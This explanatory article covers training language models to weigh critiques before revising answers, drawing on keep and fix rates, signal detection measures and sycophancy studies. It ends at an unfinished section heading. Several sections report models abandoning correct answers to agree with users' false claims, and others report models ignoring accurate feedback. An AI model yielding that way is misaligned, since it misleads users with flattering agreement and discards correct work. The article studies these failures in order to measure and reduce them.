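# Training language models to evaluate feedback before revising

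## An answer, a critique and the choice to keep or revise

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to reply to questions and instructions. Its first reply is sometimes wrong. A common remedy is to show the model a criticism of that reply and ask it to try again, but the criticism can be wrong too, so a model that always obeys will spoil some of its good answers. Training a model to evaluate feedback means training it to judge whether a criticism is right before it changes anything. Models often need this skill in ordinary use. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *REFINEBENCH*, found that about 10% of 159,134 queries people had sent to ChatGPT included a request for some form of revision.

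The process has three steps. A model, the author, gives an answer. A critic comments on it; the critic may be another model, a person, a program that runs tests, or the author itself on a second reading. The author then keeps the answer or revises it. (Research papers also call the author the actor, solver, student or generator, and the critic the reviewer or teacher.)

Suppose the question is how many pens a teacher has left after buying 15 packs of 12 and handing out 20. The author answers 160, which is right. The critic objects that the author forgot to subtract the pens the teacher handed out. The author did subtract them, so the critique is invalid, meaning that its claim about the answer is false. If the author accepts the critique and subtracts 20 again, the answer changes to 140, which is wrong. If the author had originally answered 180, the same critique would be valid, and the author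 should act on it. The critique's wording is identical in both cases, so the author has to check the calculation to tell whether the critique is valid.

Answers can be right or wrong and critiques valid or invalid, which makes four cases.

| | Valid critique | Invalid critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (160) | The critic confirms the answer. Keep it. | The critic alleges an error that is not there. Keep it anyway. |
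| Wrong answer (180) | The critic points out the missing subtraction. Revise. | The critic approves the answer, or blames the multiplication. Revise, but for a reason the critic did not give. |

Whether to revise always depends on the answer alone. The critique is evidence about the answer and sometimes includes a hint about how to fix it. The bottom right case is probably the hardest, because the author must find the error without help and revise against the critic's advice.

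### Keep rate, fix rate and final accuracy

Two numbers describe how an author behaves over many problems. The keep rate, K, is the share of initially correct answers that are still correct after the critique. The fix rate, F, is the share of initially wrong answers that are correct after it. Write a for the share of problems that the author gets right first time. A fraction a of the answers start out right and K of those stay right, which contributes aK. The remaining 1 − a start out wrong and the author repairs F of those, which contributes (1 − a)F. So:

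final accuracy = aK + (1 − a)F

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published the formula in this form in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, calling K the "confidence level" and F the "critique score". The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds however the author chooses between keeping and revising the answer.

An author with K = 0.8 and F = 0.5 keeps four-fifths of its correct answers and repairs half of its mistakes. If it starts at a = 0.7, its final accuracy is 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71, a gain of one percentage point. If it starts at a = 0.9, its final accuracy is 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77, a loss of 13 points. Out of 1,000 problems, the author that starts at 0.9 repairs 50 of its 100 mistakes but makes 180 of its 900 correct answers wrong.

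Revision raises accuracy when the repairs, (1 − a)F, outnumber the losses, a(1 − K). This means the keep rate K must exceed 1 − F(1 − a)/a. With F at 0.5, the author that starts at 0.7 accuracy needs a keep rate above about 0.786, the one at 0.9 needs about 0.944, and one at 0.98 would need about 0.99. For a given F, better authors need higher keep rates, and the share of correct answers they can lose without lowering accuracy falls toward zero as a approaches 1.

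Yang and colleagues measured these rates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, by asking each model the question again after its first answer. The table below shows their results for four models as percentages, and the last column applies the break-even rule to those figures.

| Model | First accuracy | Keep rate | Fix rate | Final accuracy | Keep rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
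| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 84.0 | 92.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 92.7 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 92.1 | 98.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its correct answers than Llama3-8B did, but its accuracy still fell. Its fix rate was also the lowest of the four, which further increased the share of correct answers it had to keep to avoid losing accuracy. Stronger models might be expected to fix a smaller share of their errors, because the mistakes they still make are presumably harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports this pattern for three models. The most accurate, at 94%, repaired 16.7% of its errors, while the two weaker ones repaired 26.8% and 29.1%. But Llama3-70B repaired a slightly larger share than Llama3-8B, so this is a tendency at best.

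The formula also covers repeated rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats K and F as constant from one round to the next. Accuracy then moves towards F/(1 − K + F), the level at which losses and repairs cancel. For K = 0.8 and F = 0.5, that level is about 0.714, whatever the author's starting accuracy. The author at 0.9 falls to 0.77, then to 0.731, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.714.

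Reported figures need some care because papers divide by different totals. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested a model on competition maths after training it with their method, SCoRe. It answered 60% of the problems correctly at first, then fixed its answers to 5.8% of all problems. Since 40% of its first answers were wrong, it fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers (5.8/40). The paper reports this 14.5% in the same sentence as a drop from 15.8% to 1.4% in correct answers that became wrong after revision, but those two figures are shares of all problems. As shares of the initially correct answers, they are about 30% and 2.3%.

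A subtler problem is that scoring can count repairs that never took place. A program usually extracts the final answer from the model's text and marks the answer wrong if the extraction fails. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that a second attempt can therefore score better just because it is easier to parse. This may have affected a result in Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, with 381 answers repaired and 44 spoiled. The 44 were 19.1% of the answers it had first got right. That is a poor keep rate, and it did little harm only because the model had so few correct answers to lose. Llama3-8B, an earlier model of the same size, began at 71.0% in tests by Yang and colleagues. Prompts and settings differ between the two studies, but a start as low as 17.4% raises the question of how many of the 381 were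 errors in arithmetic and how many were answers the program could not parse.

### What prompting achieved without training

In much of the early research, the author was also the critic. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) named this setting intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises with no outside information about whether its first answer was right. Outside feedback, such as a failed software test, a search result or a comment from a knowledgeable person, can give the author information it did not have. K and F are defined in both settings, but with an outside critic they describe the author and critic together, so the same author will have different rates with a careful critic than with a careless one.

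The first reports were encouraging. In *Self-Refine* (March 2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a single model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, without additional training. Scores rose by an average of about 20 points across seven tasks, including dialogue, code and writing sentences that had to include given words. Gains in maths were only between zero and 0.2 points, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths solutions was that everything looked good.

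Huang and colleagues re-examined such results in October 2023 and found that some earlier gains on reasoning problems came from procedures that consulted the correct answer and stopped revising once the model had reached it. In the formula, such a procedure sets K to 1, so any repair is a net gain. Accuracy fell when the procedure didn't have access to the correct answer. On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. They also reran the Self-Refine task of writing sentences around given words, this time with the requirements spelled out in the first prompt. The first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

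A month later, *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when somebody else casts doubt on a model's answer. Its FlipFlop experiment gave ten models questions from seven classification tasks, leaving out any task on which a model did little better than chance. After each answer, a simulated user replied with one of five challenges, and the model had to confirm or change its answer. If the model's reply left the choice unclear, the user asked for a final answer. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and all ten lost accuracy, with an average drop of 17 points.

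That 17-point average covers all five challenges, but the drop varied greatly with the wording. A bare "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9 and an appeal to a teacher who had called the answer wrong lowered it by 22.8. The bare question makes no claim, so it is neither valid nor invalid, and it contains no evidence about the answer. Models still changed 24.8% of their correct answers after it, which puts the keep rate at about 75%. They changed wrong answers more often, 36.4% of the time, but this is not a fix rate because a model can move from one wrong option to another. Accuracy fell because most first answers were right, and the difference between the two rates was too small to offset that.

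*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed conflicting claims about whether models can correct their own answers. The survey found no reliable demonstration that a model can improve its best first answers on general tasks just by prompting itself for feedback. Several apparent successes had used the correct answers or started from a needlessly weak first prompt. Revision did work with dependable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, and after fine-tuning on large datasets, often of more than 100,000 examples. It also worked on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check its list one name at a time. The survey concluded that the main difficulty is producing reliable feedback, which models can generally use once they have it.

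Models have improved a good deal since then, and later results are more mixed. RefineBench, which Lee and colleagues published in November 2025, has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, from law to mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Thirty-four models revised their answers over five turns. Without feedback, the strongest barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate went from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%. When the user told the models which requirements they had missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7%, GPT-5 79.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 98.4%.

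Part of that difference comes from knowing the grading criteria. Just showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist raised its score to 75.8%. Because the guided feedback always comes from the checklist, a model that follows every comment does very well. RefineBench measures how well models use good criticism, but not whether they would reject bad criticism.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2024 and early 2025 only one bit of outside information, which was whether each answer to a four-option maths question was right or wrong. Keep rates rose to between 97% and 99.9%. Fix rates ranged from 16.8% to 41.3%, compared with 33.3% for picking at random among the other three options. The signal therefore did a lot to protect correct answers but rather little to help the weaker models fix wrong ones. Without it, self-revision left accuracy about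 the same. Tao and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because a model that rereads its own answer receives no new information about the correct one.

That argument looks too strong. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles in which one must choose true or false for each variable so that a formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. With no outside help, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model kept only about 62% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. The model received no new information in either case. The results most likely differed because it could reliably check its answers to the puzzles but not to the multiple-choice questions. Zhang's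 wider survey of 29 openly downloadable models fits with this dependence on the task. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, and 20 of those 39 came from one set of yes-or-no reading questions.

### How training changes an author

Prompts can shift an author's behaviour, but they tend to raise one rate while lowering the other. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to have confidence in its answers, its average keep rate over three tasks rose from 90.9% to 96.2%, but its fix rate halved, from 29.3% to 14.6%. Telling it to look for errors raised the fix rate but lowered the keep rate to 67.8%. Researchers are therefore interested in training, which changes the model's internal numerical settings and might raise both rates together.

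Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. It trains the model on example conversations to make each word of the desired response more probable. For the pens, one example would contain the question, the answer 160, the false complaint about the subtraction, and a reply that checks the arithmetic and keeps 160. The model learns to imitate such replies, but it gets no direct signal about the bad ones it might otherwise have written.

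Preference optimisation provides that contrast by training on pairs of responses to the same conversation, one better than the other, such as a reply that defends 160 and a reply that apologises and switches to 140. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used version, updates the model directly from these pairs, without a separate model to score responses.

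In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The simplest rule is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A raw score doesn't account for how hard the problem is, so group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares responses to the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight revisions and two end in the correct answer. The average score is 0.25, so those two score 0.75 above average and the other six score 0.25 below. Training makes the two correct revisions more likely and the other six less likely, usually after dividing these differences by the spread of the scores. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

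The source of the mistakes a model practises on also matters. Data are on-policy when the model being trained has just produced them, and off-policy when they come from another model or an earlier version of the same one. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of first answers, it got better at correcting answers from that set but worse at correcting its own. Reinforcement learning normally avoids this problem because the model writes new answers during training.

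Training a model to maximise a score can damage it in other ways, for instance by pulling its writing towards odd phrasing that happens to earn points. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Kumar and colleagues train the model to maximise the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for possible responses have moved from those of the starting model. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its old habits, including how it revises.

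## Telling good critiques from bad, as opposed to changing one's mind less often

An author's keep rate can rise because the author has become better at recognising invalid critiques, or just because it changes its answers less often. Changing less often is easy, since an author that ignores every critique keeps all of its correct answers, but it also repairs none of its mistakes. The harder goal is discrimination, which means accepting valid critiques much more often than invalid ones.

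Suppose, for simplicity, that every critique alleges an error, so accepting one means revising the answer. Before training, an author accepts 90% of valid critiques and 60% of invalid ones. After training, the author accepts 60% and 20%. Nearly all of this change is a greater reluctance to revise, even though the gap between the two rates has grown from 30 points to 40, which could be mistaken for better judgement.

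### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates judgement from reluctance to accept critiques. In this theory, each critique has a score for how convincing it looks to the author, and the author accepts any critique that scores above some threshold. Valid critiques tend to score higher than invalid ones, but the two groups overlap. Better discrimination reduces the overlap, while greater reluctance alone raises the threshold and leaves the overlap unchanged.

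The standard version of the theory assumes that the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("dee-prime"):

d′ = z(acceptance rate for valid critiques) − z(acceptance rate for invalid critiques)

The function z(p) gives the point on a normal curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 that has a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An author that accepts 90% of valid critiques has its threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the average valid critique. If it also accepts 60% of invalid critiques, the same threshold is 0.25 standard deviations below the average invalid one, so the two averages are 1.03 standard deviations apart.

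A companion measure, the criterion c, locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is minus half the sum of the two z values, and a positive c indicates an author reluctant to revise. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two measures to study how language models decide when to act.

| | Valid critiques accepted | Invalid critiques accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
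| Before training | 90% (z = 1.28) | 60% (z = 0.25) | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After training | 60% (z = 0.25) | 20% (z = −0.84) | 1.09 | 0.29 |

Training moved the threshold by more than one standard deviation and d′ by less than a tenth of one. The trained author accepted 20% of invalid critiques and 60% of valid ones. With d′ unchanged, an author accepting 20% of invalid critiques would have accepted 57% of valid ones, so better judgement added about three percentage points.

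A higher threshold can still improve accuracy. Suppose 70% of first answers are right, the critic alleges an error in every answer, and each valid critique that the author accepts leads to a correct revision. Training then raises final accuracy from 55% to 74%. But the untrained author could have reached 75% with no gain in d′ by using the best threshold for this mix of critiques. Much higher accuracy requires better discrimination. With a d′ of 2, the best threshold gives 86%. If only 20% of first answers are right, however, the same training lowers final accuracy from 80% to 64%, because most of the critiques that the author newly rejects are valid.

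Rates of 0% and 100%, which are common in small tests, make z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the usual correction of adding one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of critiques. An author that accepts all 20 valid critiques then gets a rate of 97.6%.

Some evidence suggests that language models' thresholds move separately from their sensitivity. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written after a prompt that gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. In many comparisons a model gave nearly the same answer to every text, which makes d′ hard to interpret. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times. Yang and colleagues' prompt telling Llama3-8B to be confident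 in its answers seems to have had a similar effect. If repairs are counted as accepted valid critiques and spoiled answers as accepted invalid ones, the model's d′ went from 0.79 to 0.72 while its keep rate rose by five points.

### Yielding to users and heeding reliable sources

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user's mistaken view, has mostly counted how often a model gives up a correct answer. This measures how well models resist bad critiques, but not whether they accept good ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) also looked at how models respond to sources they have good reason to trust, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*

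Four frontier models answered multiple-choice questions with an added sentence endorsing an option other than the model's own answer. The sentence either stated the user's belief or cited a source such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. On half of the questions, the model's own answer was wrong and the sentence endorsed the right one. On the other half, the model was right and the sentence endorsed a wrong option.

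Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would therefore look far more robust on a test of sycophancy alone, which would miss how rarely it accepted reliable suggestions. Shapira and colleagues tried system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and, in two small open models, also adjusted the models' internal activations. These measures reduced a model's deference to reliable sources along with its deference to users. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

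This is good evidence that a low rate of yielding to users can come from a general reluctance to change. It is much weaker evidence about discrimination, because the rates pool true and false claims, and calculating d′ requires a separate rate for each. Since half of the claims were true, Sonnet 5's 98% means that it adopted at least 96% of the false claims from reliable sources, and Opus 5's 27% means that it adopted at most 54% of the true ones. But Opus 5 could have adopted 54% of the true claims and none of the false ones, which would make it an excellent judge, or 27% of each, which would mean no discrimination.

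It's also unclear whether Sonnet 5 did anything unreasonable. The prompts presented the sources as reliable, although they were wrong half the time. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge an update by the support the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. A model given a bare assertion can judge it only by its own knowledge and the source's standing. If the critique gives reasons, such as pointing out a missing subtraction, the model can check the claim itself. The experiment probably measures trust in sources more than skill at evaluating critiques.

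A second experiment tested true and false claims separately and found that removing weights that supported yielding to users made the models respond less to both. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of such weights and others in each small model to zero, then measured how far a reliable source's claim moved the log-odds of the answer it endorsed. Before the change, Llama-3.1-8B moved by 6.14 towards correct answers and 6.49 towards incorrect ones, so it hardly distinguished between them, though the two figures come from different questions. Afterwards it moved by 2.86 and 3.88, a drop of 53% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the movement towards incorrect answers fell more, by 36% compared with 25% for correct ones.

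*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for several interventions, including training. Making models less likely to give in to unsupported pressure often made them less likely to update on real evidence too, even when the optimisation targeted both behaviours. The overlap varied across models and tasks, and a method that adjusted the two behaviours along separate internal directions made modest gains on one benchmark. The two behaviours are therefore linked but perhaps separable, which is the hope behind methods such as Persuasion-Balanced Training.

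Tests can at least show the trade-off. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) scores sycophancy and stubbornness on the same questions. In its most informative condition, the user asserts one new answer while a supplied passage supports another. The model's reply shows whether it kept its original answer, followed the user or followed the passage.

### How firmly the author held its answer

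Opus 5 may also have changed fewer answers because its initial confidence in them was higher, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. An answer-change rate depends on both how strongly a claim influences the model and how confident the model was in its original answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*.

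Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the answer a user suggests 5%. The model's own answer has a lead of 2.89, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the user's claim reduces this lead by 2, the model keeps its answer. A model that started at 60% and 30% has a lead of only 0.69, so the same reduction changes its answer. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more resistant, although the claim reduced both leads by the same amount.

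Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the pretrained model through the later training that makes it an assistant. The later training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger. So when the claim was part of the original prompt, the released models changed fewer answers than their pretrained versions, even though the claim influenced them at least as strongly in most cases. A larger lead protects wrong answers just as much as right ones, so in signal detection terms it mostly raises the threshold for changing an answer.

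Results were worse when the claim came after the model had answered, which is when an author usually gets a critique. When "I think the answer is X" appeared in the prompt, the later-trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they had right, compared with 61% to 100% when it came as a reply. Several model families were barely more likely to keep their firmer answers. OLMo-2 gave up every answer even in the fifth of cases where its lead was largest. Qwen2.5 Instruct did better, giving up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. Yao and colleagues read these answers from the model's next-token probabilities, so the results may not hold for a model that reasons first. Their remedy, which is to compare two models only on questions where their leads are similar, applies more widely.

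### How far a claim should move an author

Bayes' rule gives how far a claim should move an author, which a comparison of equally firm authors leaves open. Suppose a question has four options, and the author assigns 80% probability to its own answer, 5% to option B and 15% to the other two combined. A source that is right 90% of the time, and spreads its errors evenly, says B. It would say this with probability 0.9 if B were right and 0.033 if any other option were. B's probability should rise to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.032), or about 59%, so the author should switch. If the source is right only half the time, B's probability should rise to just 14%, and the author should keep its answer. A critic that objects to every answer provides no evidence, so its objections should not change the author's probabilities.

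In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) turned the rule into a test that needs no answer key. They asked models how likely an outcome was, such as a negotiation ending in a deal, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these replies they calculated the probability each model should reach after seeing the evidence, and compared it with the probability the model stated. They then added an opinion, attributed either to a third party or to the user. The difference between these two conditions isolates deference to the user.

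All the models moved further for the user than for the third party, by amounts ranging from 0.07 in log-odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. The user's opinion generally increased a model's error when the model had already moved too far, and usually reduced it, by accident, when the model hadn't moved far enough.

Atwell and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest model on its own most consistent estimates, which cut the extra movement towards the user from 1.16 to 0.12. But much of the deference had spread to other people, since the third party's opinion, which had not moved the original model, now moved it by 0.66. Preference optimisation left more extra movement towards the user (0.41) and less towards the third party (0.29).

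The standard has two weaknesses for judging critiques. Atwell and colleagues calculate it from the evidence alone, so any weight the model gives the added opinion counts as a departure, even if the person offering it knows something useful. A model can also meet the standard by updating consistently from badly mistaken beliefs about the evidence. BASIL tests whether the size of an update fits the model's own estimates, while d′ tests whether the author accepts the true critiques.

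### Refusing correct feedback

Updating too little is also a serious failure. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models could improve with nearly ideal criticism. Whenever a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. The original model then tried again, for up to ten rounds. The test covered nine tasks and five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

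Every model levelled off below the accuracy it could have reached by using all the sound feedback. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, even the best models finished 15% to 25% short. Another model classified the problems that Claude 3.7 still had wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the task, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to Claude 3.7's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of these labels in a sample.

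"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these failures. Even when a model accepts that its calculation is wrong, it may be unable to do it correctly, and no model exceeded 20% on an unfamiliar form of multiplication. But some of the behaviour looks like stubbornness, since models often returned to the same one or two multiple-choice options after being told they were wrong. Forcing them to avoid earlier answers improved results but did not close the gap. Newer models may do better, as Claude Opus 4.1 did with the guided feedback in RefineBench.

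Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong answers and kept every correct one, so their keep rate is 100% by design. A model that followed every critique would do best on this test, so training on it alone would reward gullibility as much as the ability to tell good critiques from bad.

### Room to check the answer

Some of what looks like poor judgement comes from giving the author too little space to work. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models then wrote a reply of limited length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), before giving a final answer. The last column below, calculated from Lee's figures, counts repairs as accepted valid critiques and spoiled answers as accepted invalid ones.

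| Model and question set | Reply limit | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | 1.79 |
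| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | 0.35 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | 0.43 |

These values of d′ are probably too low, because an author can accept a valid critique and then choose another wrong option. Longer replies still raised d′ in every pair, and by a lot for the Qwen models. The objection contained no information about the specific answer, so the improvement must have come from the model's own work on the problem. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the objection lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with short replies and raised it by 5.7 points with long ones.

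Reply length also affects the apparent conflict between resisting bad critiques and accepting good ones. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, Lee could stop it from spoiling correct answers by altering its internal activations, but its repair rate then fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. An internal signal that separated repaired from unrepaired answers also helped predict which correct answers a model would abandon, but only when replies were short. Shapira and colleagues asked their models to return only the letter of an option, so they may have found a tighter link between the two behaviours than they would have with full replies. However, Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and frontier models may behave differently.

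### Comparing with a plain retry

Lee's gains are also ambiguous, because the model gave its first answer before writing any reasoning and its second after writing up to 1,024 tokens of it. The model might have improved just as much if the user had only asked it to work through the problem again.

A plain retry can settle whether an author is telling good critiques from bad or just changing its mind less often. In the retry, the same author receives the same question and first answer, and is asked to improve the answer without seeing a critique. Only the difference between the results with and without the critique counts as an effect of the critique.

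Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran this comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 500 answers to difficult questions, mostly in maths and coding, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error, such as reversing a logical condition or omitting an essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the damaged answers with either feedback explaining how to fix the error or no feedback.

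Gemini repaired 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, so the feedback contributed 9.3 points. Crediting feedback with every repair made after it would overstate its effect. Feedback helped Qwen3-8B more, raising its repair rate from 42.7% to 77.9% according to the paper's text, or from 49.2% to 80.8% according to a table. Telling the models only that there was a problem added 3.4 points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen, roughly a third of the benefit of the full feedback.

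Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that feedback helped in real conversations, raising the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less certain, because the automatic scoring agreed only weakly with human annotators on real data. When only Gemini's revision with feedback had fixed the inserted error, a strong model preferred it to the revision without feedback just 54.6% of the time. An overall preference score could therefore miss most of the benefit of a good critique, so it is safer to check whether the specific error is gone.

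For a trained author, accuracy after a plain retry has to be measured both before and after training. Suppose accuracy after a critique rises from 70% to 80%, while accuracy after a plain retry rises from 66% to 75%. The critique's contribution has grown by one point, from four to five, and the other nine points of improvement come from better second attempts. The same control is useful for invalid critiques. Yao and colleagues included a neutral follow-up, "Please give your final answer", to measure how many correct answers a model abandons without any objection. If training reduces those losses as much as it reduces losses after invalid critiques, the author has become less likely to change its answers in general and may be no better at judging critiques.

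## Training sets that mix valid and invalid critiques

To learn which critiques to accept, a model needs training examples of both valid and invalid critiques, each paired with the right response. Whoever builds the training set must therefore decide which critiques are valid. This is simple enough when a critique makes one claim, but many make several. A critic may say that the answer is wrong, explain why, and propose a fix, and any of these can be right while the others are wrong.

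Suppose the author forgets the subtraction in the pens problem and answers 180. A critic replies that the answer is wrong because 15 times 12 is not 180. The answer is wrong, but the multiplication is correct. A yes-or-no label on this critique trains the author badly either way. Labeling it "valid" and rewarding agreement teaches the author to accept false arithmetic, while labeling it "invalid" and rewarding keeping the answer teaches it to defend 180. The best response is to reject the critic's reason but still change the answer.

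Another critic might say that the author forgot to subtract the 20 pens, so the answer should be 150. This diagnosis is right but the repair is wrong, and an author that copies the repair replaces one wrong answer with another. A false critique can still help. If the critic says only that 15 times 12 is not 180, an author that reworks the whole problem to check may notice the missing subtraction and answer 160.

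Finer labels partly solve the problem of critiques that mix valid and invalid claims. *DIAGPaper* (2026) describes a system for finding weaknesses in scientific papers, in which a model playing the paper's author marks each criticism as fully valid, partially valid or invalid. It also rates how strongly the paper supports the criticism. The middle category avoids forcing a partly correct critique into "valid" or "invalid", but it doesn't tell the author which part to believe. That would require a separate label for each claim.

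### Labelling by content and by outcome

Critiques can be labeled by content, meaning whether their claims are true, or by outcome, meaning whether the author's answer is right after the revision. Outcome labels are much easier to produce because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key, while a content label needs a judge who understands the critique. But the false complaint about multiplication would get a good outcome label whenever it happened to prompt a correct rewrite.

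In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticise a stronger model's answers and the stronger model revise them. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was also relevant and useful as guidance. They checked the critique itself because checking only the outcome could let through critiques that were vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. They then trained the strong model to answer as though it had already seen the critique.

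The second check also has to catch false objections to correct answers. The outcome check doesn't require the first answer to have been wrong, so it passes such an objection whenever the author ignores it. The complaint that 160 omits the subtraction would pass this way.

This filter suits Jin and colleagues because they only wanted helpful critiques, but it would be a poor way to collect invalid ones. Some of the critiques it discards are sound, but the author model couldn't use them, as often happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the *Feedback Friction* tests. An author model trained to resist everything the filter discards would learn to resist some good advice.

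Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests how noisy outcome labels can be. For each question, they looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and reused it with other attempts at the same question. They did the same with a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The figures below are the share of questions for which at least one of 16 final answers was right.

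| Critique given to the strong model | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| One that had spoiled a right answer | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| One that had led to a repair | 92.4% | 90.9% |

The outcome label was informative on science questions, where critiques with good records did much better than those with bad records. On IFEval, critiques with bad records still beat no critique by ten points. Some of them were probably reasonable comments that happened to precede a bad revision. The extra attempt may also have helped by itself, since the model with no critique did not get to revise.

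Outcome labels may be more accurate when the critic is good. *Critique-RL* (2025), which trains critics by reinforcement learning, includes a check of 600 critiques that had helped turn a wrong answer into a right one. Of these, 96.2% had correctly judged the original answer. The other 23 or so had misjudged it, but the revised answer was still right. A less capable critic would presumably produce more critiques of this kind.

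A stricter rule can exclude most of them. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives a critic credit only if it names a real weakness, the author acts on it, and that aspect of the answer improves. The false complaint about multiplication fails this test even if the final answer is 160.

### Where invalid critiques come from

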